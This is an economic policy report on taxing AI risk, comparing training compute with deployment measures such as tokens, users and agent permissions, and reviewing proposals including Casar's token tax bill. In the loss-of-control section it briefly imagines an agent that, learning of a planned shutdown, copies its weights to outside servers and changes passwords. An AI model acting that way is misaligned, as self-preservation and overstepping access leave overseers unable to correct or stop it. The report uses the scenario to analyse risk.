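# Taxing AI risk by deployment: inference volume, users and granted autonomy compared with training compute

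## What a risk tax is and what it could be charged on

A risk tax on artificial intelligence (AI) is meant to make those who endanger others pay the expected cost of the harm, so that they reduce the danger. The idea comes from the economics of pollution. Governments have long put special taxes on tobacco and carbon emissions, among other things, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) includes catastrophic AI risk in its survey of harms that an AI tax might target.

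Nobody can measure the danger of an AI model directly, so a government has to charge a risk tax on something else that it can measure. Most discussion has settled on the computing power used to train a model. The alternatives are measures of deployment: how much a model runs, how many people use it, and what its users let it do on its own.

### External costs and corrective taxes

An external cost is a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders who aren't compensated for it. The economist Arthur Pigou used factory smoke as an example in 1920. Suppose a factory burns 100 tonnes of coal a week, and the smoke from each tonne does $20 of damage to the neighbours' washing and lungs. The owner earns well over $20 on most of those tonnes, but only $5 on each of the last 30. Burning those 30 earns the owner $150 and does $600 of damage to the neighbours. The owner burns them anyway because the factory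 doesn't have to pay for the damage.

A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax, charges the owner for the harm the smoke does to everyone else. At $20 a tonne, the owner stops burning the last 30 tonnes but still burns the other 70, because burning those is worth more to the factory than the harm it does. Faivre and Cen say the rate of a corrective tax should approximate the marginal external cost, which is the damage from one more unit of the activity.

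The worst damage from AI hasn't happened and may never happen, so a risk tax should be based on marginal expected harm. This is the extra harm to others, weighted by its probability, from one more unit of an activity. If one more unit raised the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a billion, the marginal expected harm would be $10, and the right tax would be $10 per unit.

Nobody can estimate those two numbers for AI with any confidence. Faivre and Cen concede that estimates of catastrophic risk are "inherently speculative", and they note that corrective taxes work badly where the social cost is hard to estimate. This is a serious problem for setting the rate. It matters less for choosing what to tax, because a government that can only guess at the size of a danger can still ask which quantities rise and fall with it.

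Every tax has a base, a rate and a taxpayer. The base is the quantity taxed, here tonnes of coal. The rate is the amount due per unit, here $20. The taxpayer is whoever the law makes liable, here the factory's owner. The taxpayer does not always bear the full tax, since customers bear part of it if the factory raises its prices. That is often fine for a corrective tax, because higher prices reduce sales and the factory then burns less coal.

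The choice of tax base determines what people do to avoid the tax. If the government taxes coal, a factory owner burns less coal but has no reason to fit a filter to the chimney, because the filter wouldn't change the bill. A tax on smoke would make the filter worth buying. Coal here is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the government taxes in place of the harm itself, and every base anyone has suggested for AI is also a proxy.

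Some of these possible tax bases are hard even to define. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, a US think tank, doubts that anyone can say what counts as one unit of AI output. "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble," he told Bloomberg Government in *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

### From training to use

The possible tax bases come from different stages of a model's life, beginning with training. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text. During post-training, the developer refines it, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), models learn skills such as solving science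 problems and writing code during post-training.

All of this takes arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total used to create it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) puts the post-training of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros). Pre-training reportedly took roughly as much again.

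The developer may then release the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Ordinary customers use a chat app, while businesses usually use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model and get answers back. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run these open-weight models, and the developer can no longer see who is running them or what for. A developer can also use a model internally without releasing it.

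Inference is running a trained model to produce output, and inference compute is the computing power this takes. The model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of data such as a word or part of a word, and developers usually bill API customers by the token. Inference continues after training ends, for as long as anybody uses the model, and its volume can be very large. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) can afterwards run "millions" of copies of it at once.

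Agents account for more and more of this running. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's email account, whereas a plain chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent's granted autonomy is what it may do without human approval, with which tools and for how long. Two agents can run on the same weights and use almost the same number of tokens but have very different autonomy. For example, one might draft a bank transfer for a clerk to approve, while the other sends the transfer itself.

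### Misuse and loss of control

AI has many external costs, and Faivre and Cen's list runs from higher electricity bills near data centres to discrimination in hiring. In this report, a risk tax concerns two of the most serious.

Misuse risk is the danger that people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm. For example, someone with a little laboratory training might ask a model how to make a pathogen spread more easily, get good advice and follow it.

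Loss-of-control risk is the danger that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that nobody can stop or undo. For example, an agent that keeps a company's website online might detect that the engineers plan to switch it off, copy its own weights to servers outside the company and change the passwords. By the time the engineers noticed, they could not reverse it.

Misuse requires someone with bad intentions who has access to the model, so it mostly begins when the developer releases the model or a thief steals the weights. Loss of control doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions, and it can begin inside the developer's company before the model is released. A tax base that tracks one of these dangers closely may therefore track the other poorly.

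### Why training compute came first

Training compute had an early advantage as a basis for the tax because regulators were already using it. Ord explains that for years, models gained new abilities fairly predictably as developers trained them with more computing power and data. Regulators expected the most worrying abilities to appear in the most capable models, so they used compute as a rough way to find those models.

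A developer can also calculate training compute before release, or even before training starts. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would perform about 7 × 10^25 operations (FLOP) in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. A developer can't calculate in the same way how many users a model will have or what they will ask it to do.

Few companies train on anything like this scale. According to Ord, a high threshold lets regulators target a handful of systems and leave the great majority of AI models alone. A tax office would also benefit, since it would have only a few large taxpayers to audit.

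Several laws and orders have drawn such a line:

- The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP. Models above it count as general-purpose AI with "systemic risk", and their developers face additional requirements. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model because of its capabilities. Ord points out that the compute threshold only triggers oversight once a developer places the model on the EU market.
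- California's SB 53 sets it at 10^26 FLOP and combines it with a revenue test, to pick out the firms that must meet transparency requirements.
- President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, required companies to report information about models above 10^26 FLOP.

The Californian figure already looks too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. McCandlish said a threshold at that level can miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Inference scaling, which means getting better results from a model by letting it use more computing power on each task, is a further complication.

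Even a well-placed compute threshold would not show that training compute is a good basis for a tax. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists "initial filter" among the functions of a threshold, and a filter works as long as the worrying models fall above it. A tax must also charge each model the right amount. At a uniform rate per operation, the tax on a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be ten times the tax on one trained with 10^25. That is the right amount only if the larger model's expected harm is about ten times as great, and the case for thresholds does not establish that it is.

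### What else a government could count

The candidates on the deployment side are these:

- **Inference compute** is the computing power that goes into running models, which a tax office could count in FLOP, just like training compute.
- **Tokens or API calls** measure the traffic through a model, and developers who sell access already keep count of it for billing.
- **Users**, or reach, means the number of people or organisations that use a model.
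- **Agent permissions** are the terms of an agent's granted autonomy, such as whether it can spend money or run overnight with nobody watching.

Versions of the first two have already been discussed, with other aims. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a tax on the quantity of FLOP each company uses, as a way to penalise inefficiency. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for research on token taxes, which they define as usage-based surcharges on inference at the point of sale. They are concerned with economic risks such as lower living standards.

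A risk tax should be charged on a quantity that rises and falls with the danger and that a government can tax without driving the danger elsewhere. The second condition is as hard to meet as the first. If a tax makes API tokens much more expensive, some customers will use less AI, but others will download an open-weight model and run it on rented machines, where no developer is watching for misuse. The number of taxed tokens falls in both cases, even though the danger may well rise in the second.

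Faivre and Cen argue that a charge close to the customer suits harms that grow with use, provided customers respond to prices and have less harmful alternatives. Where the harm arises in production and is hard to reverse, they would put the charge upstream, on the activity that creates it. Their example of an irreversible harm is the unrestricted availability of frontier models without guardrails. This counts against taxing deployment for at least part of the risk, because publishing a dangerous model can do the damage before there is any use to tax.

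As of December 2026, no government is known to tax AI according to its risk. The EU and California sort models or firms partly by training compute, but they use the categories to assign legal duties and attach no per-unit charge to them. The taxes under discussion mostly have other purposes. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) catalogues taxes that American policymakers have enacted, proposed or could adopt, from levies on data centres and chips to a robotaxi tax. None of its 34 headings is a charge on how dangerous a model is. The list includes a token tax, but Representative Greg Casar's bill for one in the US Congress would spend the proceeds on things like housing and child care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

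The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) names taxing AI's harms as one of three broad ways Congress could use its taxing power on AI. But Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers have jumped to asking "which tax?" before deciding what they want a tax to do.

The closest thing to an enacted risk tax is in Virginia, where lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. It may well ease the strain on the power grid, but it is a very crude measure of the risk of misuse or loss of control, because sorting holiday photos can use as much electricity as running an agent that has the passwords to a bank.

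## What makes a measurable quantity a good stand-in for risk

A rubbish charge in Charlottesville, Virginia, shows how a proxy can go wrong. In July 1992 the city began charging households $0.80 for each 32-gallon bag or can they left at the kerb. Fullerton and Kinnaman (1996), in *Household Responses to Pricing Garbage by the Bag*, counted and weighed the rubbish of 75 households before and after. The number of bags fell by 37%, but the weight fell by only 14%, so the average bag became more than a third heavier. Recycling rose by 16%. Indirect evidence suggested that illegal dumping might account for 28% to 43% of the drop in rubbish.

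Bags are easy to count, but the town's costs depend more on how much rubbish there is and where it ends up. Households charged by the bag could cut their bill by squashing the same rubbish into fewer bags, or by dumping it, which made things worse.

A base for a risk tax on AI can fail in the same ways. Four tests cover the main ones:

- The base moves with marginal expected harm. One more unit should add about the same danger, whoever adds it.
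- The payer can lower the harm by lowering the base. Faivre and Cen point out that this has to be a quantity the payer can still reduce, or the tax changes nothing at the margin.
- A tax office can measure the base and check the figure against records.
- Avoiding the tax does not raise the harm. If payers switch to something outside the tax base, total harm should fall and not just move.

*Training Compute Thresholds* used a similar list to choose a metric for regulation. The metric had to track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to circumvent, be available before release and be open to outside checks. It also had to rise with the developer's spending, so that the regulation would not cover small firms. Some of these criteria matter less for a tax. A filter only works if the figure is available before the model is released, whereas a tax office can often send its bill at the end of the year.

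The paper also describes a trade-off between how easily regulators can measure a quantity and how well it tracks risk. It recommends attaching cheaper and less definitive requirements to cruder metrics. That advice is awkward for a risk tax, because a charge high enough to change AI companies' behavior isn't cheap.

### One rate for very different systems

As with the factory's coal, the ideal tax on one more unit, t, equals the harm h that the unit does to other people:

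t = h

Trouble starts when h differs between users and the government can set only one rate.

Three hypothetical AI systems together cause $1 billion of expected harm a year. They are a popular chatbot, a service that rents out agents to businesses, and a research model that its developer uses only in-house.

| System | Outside customers | Tokens a year | Expected harm | Harm per million tokens | Bill at $1.54 per million |
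|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 50 million users | 500 trillion | $100m | $0.20 | $769m |
| Agent service | 2,000 businesses | 100 trillion | $400m | $4.00 | $154m |
| In-house research model | None | 50 trillion | $500m | $10.00 | $77m |

A charge of about $1.54 per million tokens would raise the full $1 billion if nobody cut back. But token counts rank these systems in the reverse order of their risk, so the chatbot would be charged more than seven times the harm it does, and the research model only 15 cents for each dollar of harm.

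With the same $1 billion and token counts, if every token in every system were equally dangerous, the expected harms would be $769m, $154m and $77m, and the same charge would be exactly right for all three. Whether tokens are a good base for the charge therefore depends on whether a token in the research lab is 50 times as dangerous as one in the chatbot, and nobody has good figures for this. The table also divides each system's total harm evenly over its tokens, although a few queries may account for most of the danger.

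The break-even rate isn't always the best single rate either. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out the best uniform charge for people who do different amounts of harm per unit. It is an average of their marginal harms, in which the people who respond most to price count for most:

t* = (s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + … + sₙhₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here h is the harm from one more unit used by a particular user, and s is the number of units that user gives up when the price rises by a dollar.

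Suppose a charge of $1 per million tokens would make the chatbot's users cut their use by 100 trillion tokens a year, the agent service's customers by 10 trillion and the research lab by 1 trillion. The best uniform rate is then only about $0.63, because nearly all the use the charge discourages is fairly harmless chat. If the chatbot's users would instead cut their use by 10 trillion and the agent service's customers by 30 trillion, the best rate rises to about $3.22. The $1.54 figure is right when all three would cut back by the same percentage.

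Diamond's formula assumes that demand depends only on price, so it can fail when people also respond to one another, as drivers do on a crowded road. Lecture notes by Struyven (2012), *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, give an example with two drivers, one who cares about the toll and one who cares about the traffic. A toll keeps the first off the road, and the second takes up the space this frees. The best toll in this example is zero, even though both drivers impose costs on each other.

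Something similar might happen with AI. If a charge on tokens reduced chatbot traffic, rented chips would become cheaper, and a research lab that the charge barely affected could rent more of them.

### What a wrong rate costs

Some error in the rate is unavoidable, so it matters how fast the damage grows. With linear demand, meaning that each extra dollar of tax cuts use by the same amount, the loss to society from charging one user the wrong rate is

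loss = ½ × s × (t − h)²

A small error in the tax rate causes little loss, but the loss grows with the square of the error. Suppose the rate is $2 too low and the user buys s extra units for each dollar of error, or 2s in all. The first extra unit is worth almost as much to the user as the harm it does, so the net loss on it is close to zero. The last does $2 more harm than it is worth. The average loss is therefore $1 a unit, and the total is 2s dollars. If the rate is $4 too low, there are twice as many extra units and the average loss on each is twice as large, so the total loss is four times as large.

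In the three-system example, suppose each system's token volume would fall by 5% of its original level for every dollar of tax per million tokens. With no tax, the loss is about $166m a year. A uniform charge of $1.54 lowers it to about $127m, a reduction 23% as large as three perfectly set rates would achieve. Most of the remaining loss comes from the research model, whose rate is more than $8 too low. The chatbot's loss grows from $0.5m to about $22m because the charge discourages a lot of harmless use.

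*The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) gives a quick way to compare imperfect taxes. An analyst plots each product's harm per unit against the attribute that sets its tax rate, then fits a straight line. The line's R-squared, a number between zero and one, is the share of the variation in harm that the line accounts for. Under certain assumptions, it is also the share of the possible gain that the tax achieves.

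In the 2018 working paper, Jacobsen and colleagues measure gains relative to a uniform tax already set at the right average level, not relative to no tax. A flat token charge therefore scores zero by construction, even though it beats doing nothing in the example. R-squared is more useful to a government that already has a flat charge and is considering whether to vary the rate, for instance by charging agents more than chatbots. An attribute with an R-squared of 0.5 would recover about $64m of the remaining $127m, if the regression weighted each system by its response to price.

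The result holds only if the harm per unit stays the same whatever the tax, demand is linear, and errors in the tax rate are unrelated to how strongly people respond to prices or which products they switch between. I expect AI to violate at least the first and third conditions, because developers can make a model safer, and customers who leave a taxed service may switch to something with a very different level of risk.

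Even with good data, the loss from using a proxy is hard to predict. For refrigerators, Jacobsen and colleagues found that ignoring regional differences in power-plant emissions caused little loss. Electricity tariffs that varied by time of day recovered only a modest share of the gain from real-time pricing, and for cars the R-squared between fuel-economy ratings and lifetime emissions was 0.29. There is no comparable record of AI harms on which to run such a regression.

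### Safety work that the tax ignores

A tax on a factory's output, like the tax on its coal, gives the owner no reason to fit a filter. In *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax on Pollution*, Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf (2001) estimated that, with plausible numbers in their model, a small new emissions tax did more than twice as much good as a small new tax on output.

A token charge is a tax on output in this sense. Suppose the agent service cuts its expected harm from $400m to $200m by making a person approve every large payment. Its token bill stays the same. If it also runs a second model to monitor the agents, using 20 trillion tokens a year, the bill rises by about $31m. The tax would then penalise monitoring, one of the more promising ways of preventing loss of control.

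Exempting the monitoring would help, but somebody would have to check that the exempt tokens were really used for monitoring. Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides from large heat and power producers gave firms a reason to install meters. Firms with meters paid for their actual emissions, while those without paid at an assumed rate above the typical level. A government could similarly set a high standard rate for AI services and lower it for developers who let auditors verify their safeguards, though safeguards are much harder to measure than nitrogen oxide emissions.

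Fullerton and colleagues also warn that a tax on hazardous-waste disposal can do more harm than good if it sends waste from monitored sites to illegal dumps. They think this is more likely where monitoring and enforcement cost more. For AI, the fourth test is therefore hardest to pass where users can easily move to models that no one oversees.

### Charging for use or for release

Some of the harm from a model may depend on how much people use it, and some on its existing or being available at all. A simple way to write this is

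H = F + m × q

where H is the total expected harm, F is the part that comes from creating or releasing the model, q is the amount of use and m is the extra harm from each unit of use.

In these terms, Faivre and Cen's rule puts the charge near the customer when m × q makes up most of the harm, and upstream when F does and the step is hard to undo. They count training a large model, in itself, as a possible upstream harm.

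Suppose $450m of the research model's $500m comes from building it, because someone might steal the weights or the model might escape. Only the other $50m depends on its 50 trillion tokens, so the right token charge is $1 per million rather than the $10 in the table. The $450m should be charged on the decision to build the model. Collecting the whole $500m through tokens would discourage use that does little extra harm, and the developer would pay only after taking the dangerous step of building the model.

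Coverage also matters. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on tokens or API calls would miss much of the work of training and developing models, and could push firms to move work to computing that doesn't go through an API. A tax on purchases of data-centre computing would reach both training and inference, but companies could escape it by building their own data centres. They propose charging per unit for all data-centre use, including companies' use of their own centres.

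Upstream charges have another problem in that the developer may not believe in the danger. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a developer who is more optimistic than the public about an algorithm whose outside harm grows with its number of users. Billing the developer for actual damage afterwards doesn't work well, because an optimist expects a small bill and releases too readily. Charging in advance, based on the regulator's estimate, can correct the decision about full release but may encourage too much early testing on the public. They propose that a regulator either approve the release or order a limited trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to allow the algorithm or withdraw it.

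That is a strong argument for permits where F is large, but a weaker one for everyday use, where a regulator can't sensibly approve each query.

### The first developer and the followers

The risk a model adds may depend on when it is built, which this section has so far ignored. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised this in reply to Sammet and Wale, who had proposed a tax on training data that rose with the number of parameters. The commenter argued that the first company to build a more capable model advances the frontier, and the next company to build something similar adds less risk. A carbon tax, by comparison, can charge all motorists alike because a thousand of them do about a thousand times the damage of one. The commenter suggested a levy only on models close to the state of the art, and doubted that a tax was the right tool at all when perhaps 20 firms at most could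 meaningfully advance AI.

There is formal support for part of this. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, modelled what a public release adds for people who might have found a substitute anyway:

added capability = q × e^(−λT)

In this formula, q is the model's usefulness, λ is the rate at which a group finds substitutes, and T is the number of years ahead. Commey's baseline for sophisticated attackers is λ = 0.95, so they find a substitute after about a year on average. Looking two years ahead, a release adds only about 15% of the model's usefulness to what they could expect to have anyway. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly all of it because they have almost no other route.

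So how much risk the follower adds depends on who already had access to what. If the first model is behind a developer's safeguards and the follower's weights are public, the follower may well be the more dangerous of the two. If the first was already free to download, the follower adds much less. A tax office would have to compare every model with what was already available. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model which merely copies cheap, accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, but says most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

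Comparing each model only with its predecessors is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that small increases in risk can add up to an unacceptable level unless regulators first set a level they will tolerate. If each of ten releases raised the total risk by 10%, none would look alarming compared with the one before, but the total would end up about 2.6 times its starting level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) especially cautions against using earlier open-weight releases as the baseline for new ones, since nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

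The objection also applies much better to misuse than to loss of control. An attacker who already has one capable model gains little from a second. But a second company's in-house agent can copy itself to servers outside the company whether or not the first company's agent ever tried to, so a tax discount for companies that follow the first would undercharge for that risk.

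## Raising revenue and pricing risk as different goals

The four tests for a good tax base don't include how much money the tax raises. If every factory owner fits a filter to avoid a tax on chimney smoke, the tax has achieved its purpose even though it collects almost nothing. But a government that had already spent the expected revenue would have a budget shortfall.

Most of the politicians and executives who have proposed AI taxes want to raise revenue. Their taxes might make AI safer as a side effect, but a tax base that is good for raising revenue tends to be bad for pricing risk, and vice versa.

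### What each goal needs

A tax meant to raise money works best on something people will keep buying despite the tax. Suppose the users of an AI service buy 100 units when there is no tax, and buy one unit less for every dollar of tax. A $5 tax then collects $475 and cuts use by 5%. If they instead buy ten units less for every dollar, the same tax collects only $250 but cuts use by half. A government seeking revenue would therefore prefer to tax the users who cut back less, even though taxing the others would do much more to reduce a dangerous activity.

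Receipts are also a poor guide to the right rate. In the second group, taxes of $1 and $9 per unit each collect $90, but 90 units remain in use at $1 and only 10 at $9. If each unit causes $9 of expected harm, the $9 tax is the right one and the $1 tax is far too low, even though they raise the same amount.

A tax meant to raise revenue should also have a broad base, because a low rate on everything usually does less damage than a high rate on a few things, as the loss formula in the last section implies. A risk tax should leave harmless activity alone. A charge on all tokens therefore suits a treasury, while a safety regulator would be better served by a charge on agents that can move money unsupervised. That second charge would raise little at first, and less once businesses started requiring a person to approve the payments.

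A risk tax does raise some revenue. The factory in the coal example still burns 70 tonnes a week, so at $20 a tonne its owner pays $1,400 a week in tax. But *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts taxes on external costs among those that can raise only limited revenue.

### The case for taxing AI at the till

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia, worry that AI will take over work that people now do for wages. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), the plain-language version of their argument. If wages shrink as a share of the economy, the government will need something else to tax. Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption for as long as people remain the main consumers of what the economy produces.

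They rely on a 1971 result by James Mirrlees and Peter Diamond, the economist behind the uniform-charge formula in the last section. It concerns inputs, the things businesses use to make other things. Take an insurer that can process a batch of claims with either $100 of AI or $110 of clerks' time:

1. With no tax, the insurer uses AI, and the work takes $100 of the country's resources.
2. The government puts a 20% tax on AI that businesses use. AI now costs the insurer $120, so it goes back to clerks at $110. The same claims get processed with $10 more of resources, and the government collects nothing.
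3. The government taxes insurance policies instead. Customers pay the same tax however the insurer processes claims, so the insurer keeps using the cheaper method.
4. The tax on policies puts some customers off buying insurance. A tax on inputs does that too, if insurers pass it on, and it wastes resources as well. A government that can tax the final product therefore has no revenue reason to tax the input.

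The result needs some strong assumptions, including that the government can tax all the final goods it needs to, at whatever rates it likes.

Korinek and Lockwood judge AI taxes accordingly. A compute tax falls on chips and data centres, which are inputs, and they compare it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". They would use one for revenue at this stage only if something limited how far the government could tax consumption. A token tax is fine if consumers pay it, and governments could collect it through existing sales taxes or value-added tax, but business purchases should be exempt. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Anthropic had no input into the analysis.)

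That exemption would be a serious mistake in a risk tax. In the three-system example, a consumer token tax would apply only to the chatbot and miss $900 million of the $1 billion in expected harm.

Korinek and Lockwood don't rule out a corrective tax. They set aside social harms and existential risk in a footnote because their subject is revenue, but they include taxing external costs among the standard lessons for today's economies. They also discuss one reason to tax inputs after all. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz found in separate work that, where redistribution is costly, a tax on machines that replace workers can steer inventors towards tools that make workers more productive. Korinek and Lockwood extend this to compute and token taxes. This exception protects wages, and they don't work out a similar one for catastrophic risk.

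The insurer's choice in the example harms nobody else. But if processing the claims with AI did $15 of expected harm to outsiders, the full cost of the AI method would be $115, and the clerks would be cheaper. A $15 charge would make the insurer choose the clerks. In this case, the tax on an input removes waste, and it has to apply to businesses because the harm arises there.

*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), from an economist's newsletter, Economic Forces, raises the opposite possibility, that computing power has external benefits because cheaper chips and new uses help people who never paid for them. In that case, the right corrective tax could be negative, which is a subsidy. The economist is wary of such arguments in general, since anyone can assert that AI is wonderful or that it will kill us.

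The objection is strongest against a uniform charge on all computing, because its single rate has to reflect both the benefits of drug discovery and the dangers of all other uses. A charge on a narrower base could exempt drug discovery.

Korinek and Lockwood see a larger role for compute taxes in a more distant second stage, when AI systems own much of the economy's capital and reinvest what they produce instead of selling it to people. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4%. This tax is still meant to raise revenue, and it assumes that the government retains enough control over the AI systems to collect it.

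### Three proposals

In May 2026 the investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI providers, Digital Today reported. Open-source models and AI running on people's own devices would be exempt. Cuban mainly argued that providers would find ways to use fewer tokens, which would ease the load on the power grid. He expected the charge to raise about $10 billion a year at first, to reduce the federal debt or help workers displaced by AI. Raising $10 billion at the full 50 cents would require 20 quadrillion taxed tokens a year.

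Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, replied that AI companies already have enough reason to be efficient. He said the charge would make foreign models more attractive and lead the government to track all AI use. David Friedman objected to using tokens as the unit, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. A million tokens might be spam or valuable legal analysis, and the same text can take two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English.

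Amodei made an older proposal in May 2025, when he suggested a "token tax" in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government "and is redistributed in some way". He offered the tax as a response to mass unemployment and said it was against his own economic interest. The article added that it could raise trillions of dollars. Raising $1 trillion at 3% would take about $33 trillion of AI revenue, roughly what the US economy produces in a year, so it would require a far larger AI industry or many years.

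Amodei has since talked more about other taxes. In a January 2026 essay, he favoured a progressive tax, either a general one or one aimed at AI companies' outsize profits, according to Fortune (2026). In a separate blog post, he suggested that a universal basic income might be necessary, funded by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*).

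The most detailed of the three is Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, which he introduced on 6 August 2026. Its official purpose, in the record of U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), is to tax "artificial intelligence token usage" and set up a Work Protection Administration. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, companies that develop, sell access to or modify large foundation models would pay

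tax = the larger of 2% × V and 3% × R

where V is the market value of the tokens a company processes and R is what it receives for AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt. These rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, on a measure called U-4 that includes people who have given up looking for work. Above that, both rates rise. All the proceeds would go into a trust fund for the new agency and its job-creation grants.

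In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said he taxes the larger of two measures so that companies can't cut their bills by redefining a token. But if a company sells all its tokens at market price, their market value (V) is about the same as its revenue (R), so the 3% tax on R is always larger. The 2% tax on V is larger only when V is more than one and a half times R, which could happen if a company gives a lot of its service away. A company that processed tokens worth $10 billion but received only $5 billion would owe $200m on the tokens instead of $150m on the sales.

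Both parts of the "token tax" are based on dollar values rather than token counts, which makes it look much more like a sales tax. In May, Casar had wanted to measure the number of tokens and the computing power used to train and run models (*Tax AI to Create Jobs*, The American Prospect, 2026).

None of the three men presents his tax as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. In his article, Casar says Congress will also need safety protocols against out-of-control AI, but he treats them as a separate policy. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), is about jobs throughout. One supporter it quotes, the computer scientist Serena Booth, points out that the tax will raise little if the predictions of mass job losses are wrong.

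Tying the rate to employment makes sense as insurance against unemployment, but it would be a strange way to insure against disaster. AI could become far more dangerous while employment stayed high, and the rate would remain at its minimum.

### Fifty cents or 3%

A fixed charge per token affects very different uses from a charge set as a percentage of the price. Among current models, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (what it reads) and $40 per million output tokens (what it writes), according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens at OpenAI's listed standard rate.

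Suppose a job uses one million tokens, of which the model reads 800,000 and writes 200,000, and the provider passes on the whole tax. The fixed charge in this example is a full 50 cents and applies to both kinds of token.

| | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price before tax | $0.18 | $14.40 |
| Price with 50-cent charge | $0.68 (up 278%) | $14.90 (up 3.5%) |
| Price with 3% charge | $0.185 (up 3%) | $14.83 (up 3%) |

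The two taxes are almost the same for Fable, but for Luna the fixed charge is more than 90 times the percentage tax. The fixed charge would nearly quadruple costs for a shop that uses Luna to translate thousands of product listings, and the shop might well stop. A security team that runs Fable for days on a hard problem would hardly notice the charge. On the half-price tier in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Luna's job costs 9 cents before tax, and the fixed charge would make it more than six times as expensive.

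The fixed charge also makes the expensive model relatively cheaper. Fable costs 80 times as much as Luna before tax but only about 22 times as much after, so some customers would switch to Fable. Anthropic warns that Fable is capable enough to be misused to build dangerous bioweapons or launch wide-reaching cyberattacks, and it uses safeguards to block or limit such work. A tax that encourages people to switch from a cheaper model to this one is hard to defend as a risk tax.

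The 3% charge leaves the ratio at 80. Price rises at least roughly with capability, so a percentage charge is probably the less bad of the two for comparing models on sale at the same time.

A percentage tax does worse over time. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cost $10 and $50, so the same job cost $18 and a 3% tax would have been 54 cents. Fable 5.2 is better at coding, science and computer use, yet the tax on it would be only 43 cents. A price cut lowers the tax without making the model less dangerous. Like a token charge, a percentage tax can also penalise safety work, because it taxes the higher prices that pay for that work.

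For agents, the size of a per-token charge depends heavily on whether cached tokens count. An agent on a long task rereads the same material many times, and developers charge much less for rereading text that they have stored in a cache. Suppose an agent running on Fable rereads 10 million cached tokens at $0.20 per million, reads 500,000 new ones and writes 200,000. That costs $14, excluding any fee for storing the text. The agent is equally dangerous however it is taxed, but a charge of 50 cents per million tokens adds $5.35, or 38%, if cached tokens count and 35 cents if they are exempt. The 3% charge adds 42 cents either way.

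### Would a revenue tax reduce risk anyway?

Supporters of a revenue tax can reply that any tax on AI means less AI, and therefore less risk. Casar makes a version of this argument about jobs, calling slower adoption "a feature as much as a bug". Economic Forces quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which the economist Simon Johnson called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation".

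Gordon and Patel, writing for the Tax Policy Center in Washington, think this asks too much of one tax. A tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base and gives up some growth, while one that raises real money probably does little to slow AI down. They see the problem in each of the main designs:

- A compute tax discourages the training that makes models better, and its base shrinks as training becomes more efficient.
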